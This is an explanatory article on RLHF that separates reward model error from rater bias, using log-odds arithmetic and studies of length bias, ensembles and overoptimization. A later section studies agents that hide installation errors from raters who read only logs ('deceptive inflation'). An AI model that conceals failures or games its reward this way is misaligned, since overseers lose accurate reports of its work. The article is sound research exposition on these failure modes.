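# Telling reward model error apart from faithful learning of rater bias

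## How human ratings become a reward, and two ways this goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model to those choices so that it can score any answer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The method suits aims that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as the right tone or amount of detail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn what people want by watching what they choose.

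Inferring what people want from their choices can go wrong in two ways. People sometimes choose the worse answer, and the reward model sometimes predicts their choices incorrectly. Either error can lead a language model to pad its answers, and the padding looks the same whichever error caused it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The three stages of RLHF proper followed.

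First, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A person who does this work is a rater (another language model can stand in for one), and each recorded choice between two answers is a preference label. The label records only which answer the rater liked more. Some developers have let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they still reduced the mark to a choice between the two answers before training. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong.

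Next, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons covering 33,000 prompts. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. The team trained theirs only to predict which answer their contractors would prefer.

The last stage produced the model that users would meet, which the field calls the policy. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process can drive a policy into nonsense that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for straying. The policy then maximizes

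average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. A low β means high optimization pressure. Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. No rater reads the answers at this stage. The reward model stands in for the raters, on text they never saw, until somebody collects new labels.

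The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, leading developers run many rounds of training, use labels from both people and AI raters in proportions they do not publish, and train separately on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

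### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give A a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Run backwards, the formula turns a probability P into a score difference:

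r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero for an even split, positive when A gets most of the choices and negative when B does.

To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a label is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below.

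Now suppose that many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. Writing d for the score difference r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

−p ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − sigmoid(d)),

and its slope with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where sigmoid(d) = p, that is, where the reward model gives A exactly the share of choices that the raters gave it. This is faithful learning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the case of a pair on which 51% of raters prefer one answer. An accurate reward model puts that answer slightly ahead, by 0.04 points on the formula above. Whether the 51% were right appears nowhere in the calculation. If they were wrong, a perfectly fitted reward model is wrong with them.

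The same example shows that a policy can go wrong even when the reward model is sound. Xiao and colleagues prove that a policy trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting model will always give the highest-scoring answer, so a 51 to 49 split among raters becomes 100 to 0 in the policy's output. This fault arises in the final stage of training and is separate from the two discussed here.

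### Two gaps between three judgments

For any pair of answers there are three things to know. One is how the answers compare by an outside standard, meaning a judgment of quality that does not rest on the original raters, such as a fact check or a test suite for code. Another is how often the raters prefer A. The last is the probability that the reward model gives to A. With all three on the log-odds scale, the two faults are simple differences:

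rater bias = raters − outside standard

reward model error = reward model − raters

Add them together and the raters' figure cancels, which leaves the full distance between the reward model and the outside standard.

Suppose two answers are equally good by the outside standard but one is longer, so the log-odds of preferring the longer one should be 0. Raters pick the longer answer 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. The reward model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred, which is 1.39. Rater bias is then 0.20, and reward model error is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19. The reward model learned about a seventh of its tilt towards length faithfully from the raters and added the rest. The split could also be calculated in percentage points, with 5 from the raters and 25 from the reward model, but log-odds are the units of the reward, so 1.39 is the extra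 reward the policy gets for writing the longer answer.

The table compares this case with three others. All the figures are invented. In each case, the two answers are equally good, and the percentages refer to the longer one.

| Case | Raters | Reward model | Rater bias | Reward model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly added | 55% | 80% | +0.20 | +1.19 | +1.39 |
| Wholly learned | 80% | 80% | +1.39 | 0 | +1.39 |
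| Partly offset | 45% | 70% | −0.20 | +1.05 | +0.85 |
| Cancelled | 70% | 50% | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |

A policy trained in the "mostly added" case would collect the same bonus for length as one trained in the "wholly learned" case, even though the reward model in the latter matched the raters' preferences exactly. The "partly offset" case has a counterpart in real reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people and found that superficial features of answers, such as verbosity, correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. These figures measure only reward model error, not whether people were right to slightly disfavor the features.

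In the "cancelled" case, the reward model matches the outside standard exactly on this pair, but only because it failed to learn its raters' preference for length. Improving its fit to the raters would make the outcome worse by raising the bonus for length from 0 to 0.85.

When the outside standard is a verdict rather than a probability, such as whether code passes its tests, rater bias has a direction but no exact size. Reward model error still has a size, because both of its terms are probabilities.

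The arithmetic also leaves out two complications. First, raters may share no single preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater a separate utility and fits one reward to their pooled choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings may not always express preferences, because removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Second, someone must choose the standard for "better". *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) takes the preferences of real-world users as the target, while Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a mostly in-house group of contractors and researchers.

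### Where the distinction comes from

A 2023 survey of RLHF by Casper and colleagues lists problems with human feedback separately from problems with the reward model. The first list includes raters who are careless, short of time, poorly chosen or unable to judge the task well. The second includes cases in which it is hard to train a good reward model "even from high-quality human feedback". A third list covers policies that turn out badly even though the reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Each list after the first assumes that the previous stage went well, so the survey can help readers identify the causes of failures as well as recognize them.

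One of the survey's examples of trouble with human feedback can serve as a pure case of rater bias. Raters always recognise answers of type A as worth 1. They recognise answers of type B as worth 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise miss their merit and value them at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth more on average. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score A higher by 0.41, so better fitting won't correct the error. In the survey's account of reward model problems, by contrast, the labels may all be correct, and the model still scores new answers badly because many different scoring rules agree with the same labels.

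The survey's categories do not match the two gaps exactly. Casper and colleagues mention under both headings that reward models learn what people approve of rather than what benefits them. By the definitions above, a reward model that tracks approval accurately has no error, and the fault is in what people approve of.

Later researchers have attributed the same symptom to different causes. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats a preference for length as a bias of each individual rater and adds a term for it to the reward. Zhao and colleagues, whose earlier work it cites, handled length inside the reward model, through a separate output that they discarded before training the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a general rule. If the reward comes from a checker, such as a set of unit tests, a tilt towards bad answers means the checker was wrongly specified.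 If the reward comes from preferences, they regard a systematic tilt as a "statistical footprint" of the raters' feedback. The rule is sound when the reward model has learned faithfully, but the correlations in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are evidence against assuming that it has, since the reward models in that study favoured features that people mildly disfavoured. Lambert considers it an open question which training errors lead to which failures in the finished model.

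Telling the two faults apart matters because the most obvious remedy, buying more labels, works on only one of them. Suppose again that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With 100 such labels, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.20, as large as the bias itself, so a reward model fitted to them could easily show no bias or twice the true bias. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the estimate settles near 0.20. Buying more labels from the same raters will not move it towards 0, because the new labels have the same bias. More labels can remove the 1.19 that the reward model added, provided that they cover the kinds of answer on which the model goes wrong. Better raters, or the same raters with more time and a fact check to hand, would shrink the 0.20 but could leave a badly fitted reward model as badly fitted as before.

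Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some of the labels and counting how often the model predicts them, but this does not show which fault is present. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, puts the best accuracy that developers commonly reach at 60 to 75% and calls for research into the causes of the shortfall. Because the held-back labels come from the same raters as the rest, a reward model can score well however biased the raters are. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, since raters disagree with one another and no reward model can predict both sides of a disagreement.

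## How a reward model departs from its raters

A reward model learns about its raters from a limited set of their choices, but it must also score the many answers a policy can write that are unlike any in that set. Its scores for those answers depend on the rule it happened to learn from the labels, the random seed used in training, and the language model it was built on, so they may differ from the raters' own judgments.

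### Features that stand in for quality

Raters often have good reason to choose the longer of two answers, because it contains more information. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to detect the extra information or just the extra length, and length is much easier to detect.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this shortcut with 7-billion-parameter models and three sets of preference labels. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains preferences inferred from votes on StackExchange, a technical question site. RLCD has no raters, and its labels record whether a language model was prompted for a better or a worse answer.

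| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training the policy, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained when comparing answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

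The high correlations alone do not prove reward model error. A reward model given only the lengths of the WebGPT answers, and fitted perfectly to the labels, would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23 points. It would therefore rank the longer answer first every time, although raters chose it only 56% of the time.

Two further results are harder to explain as faithful learning. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won. They also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and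 reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favored length. On WebGPT, the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so the original reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

The team then trained policies without the learned reward, using a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred these policies' answers to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for policies trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the formula did slightly better than the learned reward, 64% to 63%. The simulated raters were language models and may have favored length, so these figures are poor evidence of quality, but they suggest that the learned reward contributed little beyond length.

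*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared its reward model directly with people. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and the reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). The gap was much wider when the edit also made the summary shorter, with the reward model preferring the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

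A reward model can learn to use formatting as a shortcut from very few labels. *From Lists to Emojis* removed every answer with lists or bold text from a public preference set, then added a small number of artificial pairs. Each pair held two versions of one answer, and the version with the list or bold text always won. The paper trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 pairs built the same way. Without the artificial pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when artificial pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, which was at most about 500 pairs. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

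A few hundred labels were enough because none of the other pairs contained lists, so every label with any information about lists recorded the same preference. The reward model fitted those labels well, but it would be wrong about raters in general if they did not share that preference. This risk is greatest for features that rarely appear in the data.

A reward model can also fail to learn something that influenced its raters. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on a public set of dialogue preferences. None reached 0.74 from the text alone, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. The labels must therefore have contained information that the text-only models missed, and disagreement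 among raters cannot explain that part of the shortfall.

The shortcuts a model learns depend on the model as well as on the labels. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied text classifiers rather than reward models. It confirmed that one network relied on nine of ten surface cues in its training data, while another trained on the same data relied on six.

### Same labels, different scores

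Even two copies of the same model can learn different rules. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference labels, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

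The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out labels. At the largest size, they correctly predicted an average of 71.4% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% of choices between dialogue replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). They differed much more on new answers. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Some of those disagreements must have been between answers of nearly equal merit, but the answers each model scored highest also got markedly lower scores from models from other pretraining runs. Training a policy widened the disagreement.

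If two reward models predict that raters would prefer different answers, at least one prediction is wrong. The experiment therefore revealed reward model error without new ratings. Rater bias cannot explain the disagreement, because all the models for a task learned from the same labels.

One remedy is to combine several reward models, since some of their errors should cancel out if each model makes different mistakes. Their scores first need a common baseline, because training fixes only the differences between a model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that held the scores near zero, then combined five models using methods such as the mean or median. On the summaries, the sample that a single reward model picked from many beat the starting model's answer 85.3% of the time on average. Combining five models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and combining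 five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. In the dialogue labels, about 8% of preferred answers and 8% of rejected ones were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Its summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the labels were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

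Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known limit of ensembles, whose members tend to disagree usefully about close calls near the training data but can all extend the same mistaken rule far from it. Similarly, the evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same labels, missed some of the decline in quality detected by PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels.

Agreement between reward models is therefore only weak evidence that they predict raters' judgments accurately. It is no evidence that those judgments are correct, because every model in an ensemble learns the same rater bias from the same labels. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one network, average the parameters of several models, or send each answer to specialized components.

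### Leanings inherited from the base model

Pretraining seeds mattered more than later seeds in those experiments, which suggests that some of a reward model's behavior is set before it is trained on preference labels. The format study provides weak evidence of the same effect. Its reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time, although none of its training pairs contained any. With only 200 test pairs, that result is about two standard errors from an even split.

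Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading public reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Using word lists from psychology, they found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about communion, meaning ties with other people, such as "love" and "friends". The group had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same labels. The Llama model's top answers were versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma model's were versions of "Love".

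The underlying language models already differed in this way before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues showed this partly with a piece of mathematics from RLHF. For any two language models there is a reward that would turn the first into the second under RLHF's penalized objective. Apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt, that reward is

ln(probability under the second model / probability under the first model).

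The team calculated the score for the step from Gemma to Llama, giving little weight to words that neither model would use. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" was second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Training on more preference labels reduced the difference between reward models but did not eliminate it. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed early, stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed. In a separate series with between 13,000 and 106,000 labels, it took roughly 100,000 to offset most of the difference, and that number still did not close the gap between either model and a third, Alibaba's Qwen. Another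 group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 labels, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

Since the labels were identical, rater bias cannot explain why the trained models differed. But the study does not establish which model was further from its raters, because it compared reward models with one another and not with people. It also relied mainly on one-word answers, where ordinary preference labels offer little guidance. Raters who compare explanations of tax law or computer code reveal almost nothing about whether they value freedom above love, so the base model's tendencies can persist most easily on questions like that.

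### Good answers to the wrong question

A reward model scores a prompt and an answer together, but the two answers in a training pair always share a prompt. The model can predict many labels correctly by learning which answer reads better, without learning whether either one fits the question.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test for this. They searched four datasets for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different correct answers. One of their illustrations pairs a question about what RAM stands for with the same question about ROM. "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory" are equally fluent, so which is right depends only on the prompt. The first part of the test measures whether the reward model, given one prompt, scores the matching answer higher than the other. The second measures whether it scores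 an answer higher with its own prompt than with the similar one.

Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained separately on the four datasets were right 53.6% of the time on the first part and 49.4% on the second. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%.

That gap is mostly reward model error, since people could tell which answer belonged to which prompt. Its exact size is less certain. The people were three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, rather than the raters who produced the training labels. The reward models were also small by current standards, and the team updated only a small part of each. But the cause of the weakness does not depend on model size. Ordinary preference pairs seldom include a good answer to a different question, so they do little to teach a reward model that such an answer is bad.

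### What optimization pressure does to small errors

A reward model error that affects few ordinary answers can still affect most of a policy's output. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except one kind of bad answer, which it always puts first. If one answer in a thousand is of this kind, only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples returns this kind of answer 1.6% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Training a policy on the reward model's scores can raise the share further, because it makes high-scoring answers more common among the samples.

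Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts against one early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Human labelers compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

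Because labelers supplied both the training data and the later judgments, this decline is evidence of reward model error, whatever biases the labelers had. Labeler confusion is also an unlikely explanation, since labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Tracing such a decline precisely takes more human ratings than most teams can afford to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then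 optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, they found that the gold score gained

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n samples, and

d(α − β ln d) with reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, and it still fit.

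Larger proxies and more labels both improved the outcome, but with fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger policies did not exploit the proxy more than smaller ones. A KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from the initial policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

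Random noise in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is then

s × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so more optimization still helps. The gold score falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

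In this design the gold model is both the rater and the outside standard, so rater bias, which is the difference between the two, is zero for every pair of answers. Any divergence between proxy and gold is therefore reward model error. Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend. Their curves show how much damage reward model error can do alone, but not how much of the damage in a real system comes from it, because real raters have biases that the gold model does not.

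More labels should reduce this kind of error, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In their theory, the most that any policy can gain in true reward is

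σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Once K passes about ln(pM), moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

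The useful limit on K grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. Measured gold scores followed the predicted pattern closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, and the same law held when the labels were noisy. This is a little surprising, because the theory treats the reward of each answer as independent of all the others, so nothing can be learned about one answer from a label on a similar one. Real reward models do generalize between similar answers. If the law holds more widely, buying more labels will reduce reward model error, but each further gain will require far more labels than the last.

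### What accuracy on held-back labels predicts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy on held-back labels predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the others as proxies. For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model. They also measured how much a policy improved when trained on the proxy, as a fraction of the improvement from the same training on the gold model.

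More accurate proxies tended to give better policies. The correlation was 0.75 when choosing the best of n samples and 0.64 with reinforcement learning, so accuracy accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation in results. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. On mathematics prompts, the rank correlation under reinforcement learning was only 0.15.

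Gao and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how many labels they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. The results may be compatible, because loss, unlike accuracy, takes a model's confidence into account, and because Gao and colleagues varied only size and data within one family of models. But in the seed experiments, reward models with almost the same accuracy regularly chose different answers, which also counts against relying on accuracy.

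Accuracy gives every pair the same weight and counts only which answer the reward model scored higher. Slightly misordering two good answers therefore lowers accuracy as much as giving a terrible answer an enormous score, though a policy optimized hard against the reward model will exploit the second mistake and be barely affected by the first. The held-out pairs also resemble the training pairs, so they contain few of the strange answers that a policy later produces. Wen and colleagues predicted the results of reinforcement learning somewhat better by having the reward model rank several answers to each prompt instead of two.

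## How raters come to prefer the worse answer

A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would still reward bad answers wherever most raters preferred them. Careless raters sometimes choose the worse answer by accident, but it does far more damage when careful raters repeatedly choose it for shared reasons.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose 80% of raters would choose the better of two answers, but each rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The better answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons. If raters slip 30% of the time, it wins 62%. Slips pull the result towards an even split, but they reverse it only if raters slip more than half the time. Below that rate, a reward model with enough labels will still rank the two answers correctly, although the gap between their scores shrinks. At a 30% slip rate, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

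Suppose one answer is plain but correct and the other is polished but wrong. Raters who spot the error choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and raters who miss it choose the correct answer 35% of the time. If only 20% of raters spot the error, the correct answer wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 46% of comparisons. As with the preference for length, more labels from the same raters would only make the wrong result more certain. The correct answer wins most comparisons only if more than about 27% of raters spot the error.

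These figures are invented, and real mistakes are rarely so easy to sort. For example, raters who contradict themselves may still lean one way overall.

### Errors that raters do not see

Checking a fact takes much more effort than noticing a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how this affects ratings, using 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

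Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, by about one point. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35 points, and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it by 0.21.

These weights alone do not prove rater bias, since a person might sincerely care more about a refusal than about a false detail in a product description. Also, if the first group missed many factual errors while checking, the estimated weight on such errors would probably be too small.

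A second experiment showed that crowdworkers missed many errors. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 more texts, using hidden instructions to make some cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error as an outside standard. Excluding refusals, the rate at which crowdworkers reported factual errors was 5 percentage points below the researchers' rate for cautious texts, 16 points below for texts with no special instruction, and 22 points below for authoritative texts.

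The crowdworkers even got one comparison backwards. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included texts written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated them below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked these texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. They may have let a general impression influence their judgment of the details.

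The researchers used their own judgment as the outside standard, and they acknowledge that it was not strictly unbiased. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but better answers may sound more assertive, so it is unclear how much a confident tone raises overall scores. The evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that raters overlook more factual errors when the writing is confident. Tone is only one possible source of bias, since raters may also favor answers that agree with the user.

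### Judging from a partial view

The crowdworkers might have found those errors with more time and effort, but neither would help a rater who never receives the necessary information. For example, an AI agent may run a long series of commands on a computer while its rater reads only a log of the results.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such a rater. In their model, the rater knows that the log is incomplete, considers what might have happened, and averages over the possibilities:

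perceived value = sum over possible events of (rater's probability for the event, given the log) × (true value of the event).

The rater then chooses between two logs using the Bradley-Terry formula, with perceived values in place of true ones.

One of their examples is an agent that has to install software called CUDA. The agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If it does so and the installation fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had never attempted the installation. The values below are invented. In them, a hidden failure is worse than a reported one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. They are based on a rater who, finding nothing about CUDA in the log, thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step.

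| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error reported | An error message | −1 | −1 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −3 | −0.3 |
| Installation skipped | Nothing | 0 | −0.3 |

The rater values the hidden failure 0.7 points above the reported one, so they prefer it 67% of the time. Its true value is 2 points lower, so they should prefer it only 12% of the time. Rater bias on this pair is therefore 0.7 − (−2) = 2.7 points, and a reward model that learned faithfully would include all of this bias in the policy's reward. When the installation works, the log looks the same whether or not errors are suppressed, so suppressing them doesn't lower the policy's reward. The policy therefore gets the most reward by suppressing errors every time.

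The rater in this example reasonably believes that an empty log means the agent skipped the step, since before training that may well be true. The belief becomes false as the policy learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved would value the policy correctly on average.

If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than one-third likely, the agent would no longer benefit from hiding the error. But suspicion can also make ratings less accurate. In another example, the agent installs the NumPy package, which shows no message when installation succeeds. Raters who assume that silence means the agent did nothing will undervalue the successful installation. The policy can then get a higher rating by printing a long log, even though the raters would rather not read one.

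Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, a term that does not imply intent, and the second overjustification. They prove that, when each event always produces the same log, at least one of the two must appear whenever RLHF produces a policy that is not truly the best. The proof compares that policy with a truly best one that RLHF would not select. RLHF's policy has a higher perceived value but a lower true value, so raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best one.

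The result holds even with unlimited comparisons. It assumes raters who are ideal except for their limited view, and the supporting experiments used simulated raters. The work therefore shows that a limited view can produce rater bias, but not how often it does so in practice.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Raters' choices may also depend on how capable they think the system is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who watches the car drive perfectly along the cliff may prefer the shorter route. If the trained car is less skilled than the rater assumed, training it on that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

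In their model, raters judge an action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as they imagine it would. The best belief for a rater to hold is whichever one leads to the best policy that training can actually produce, which may be far from perfect. In a simplified setting, the team proves that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the policy's expected return by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

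where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.99, the loss could be as much as 100 times the original misjudgment.

One experiment tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid that contained two cliffs. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the raters' assumption about how often this happened could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, feedback from raters who knew this produced a policy with an average return of 7.9, compared with 1.7 when raters assumed that 30% of moves were random. When half of the moves were random, the average return was −7.4 with raters who knew the rate and −8.5 with raters who assumed no random moves. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, assuming no random moves gave a better result.

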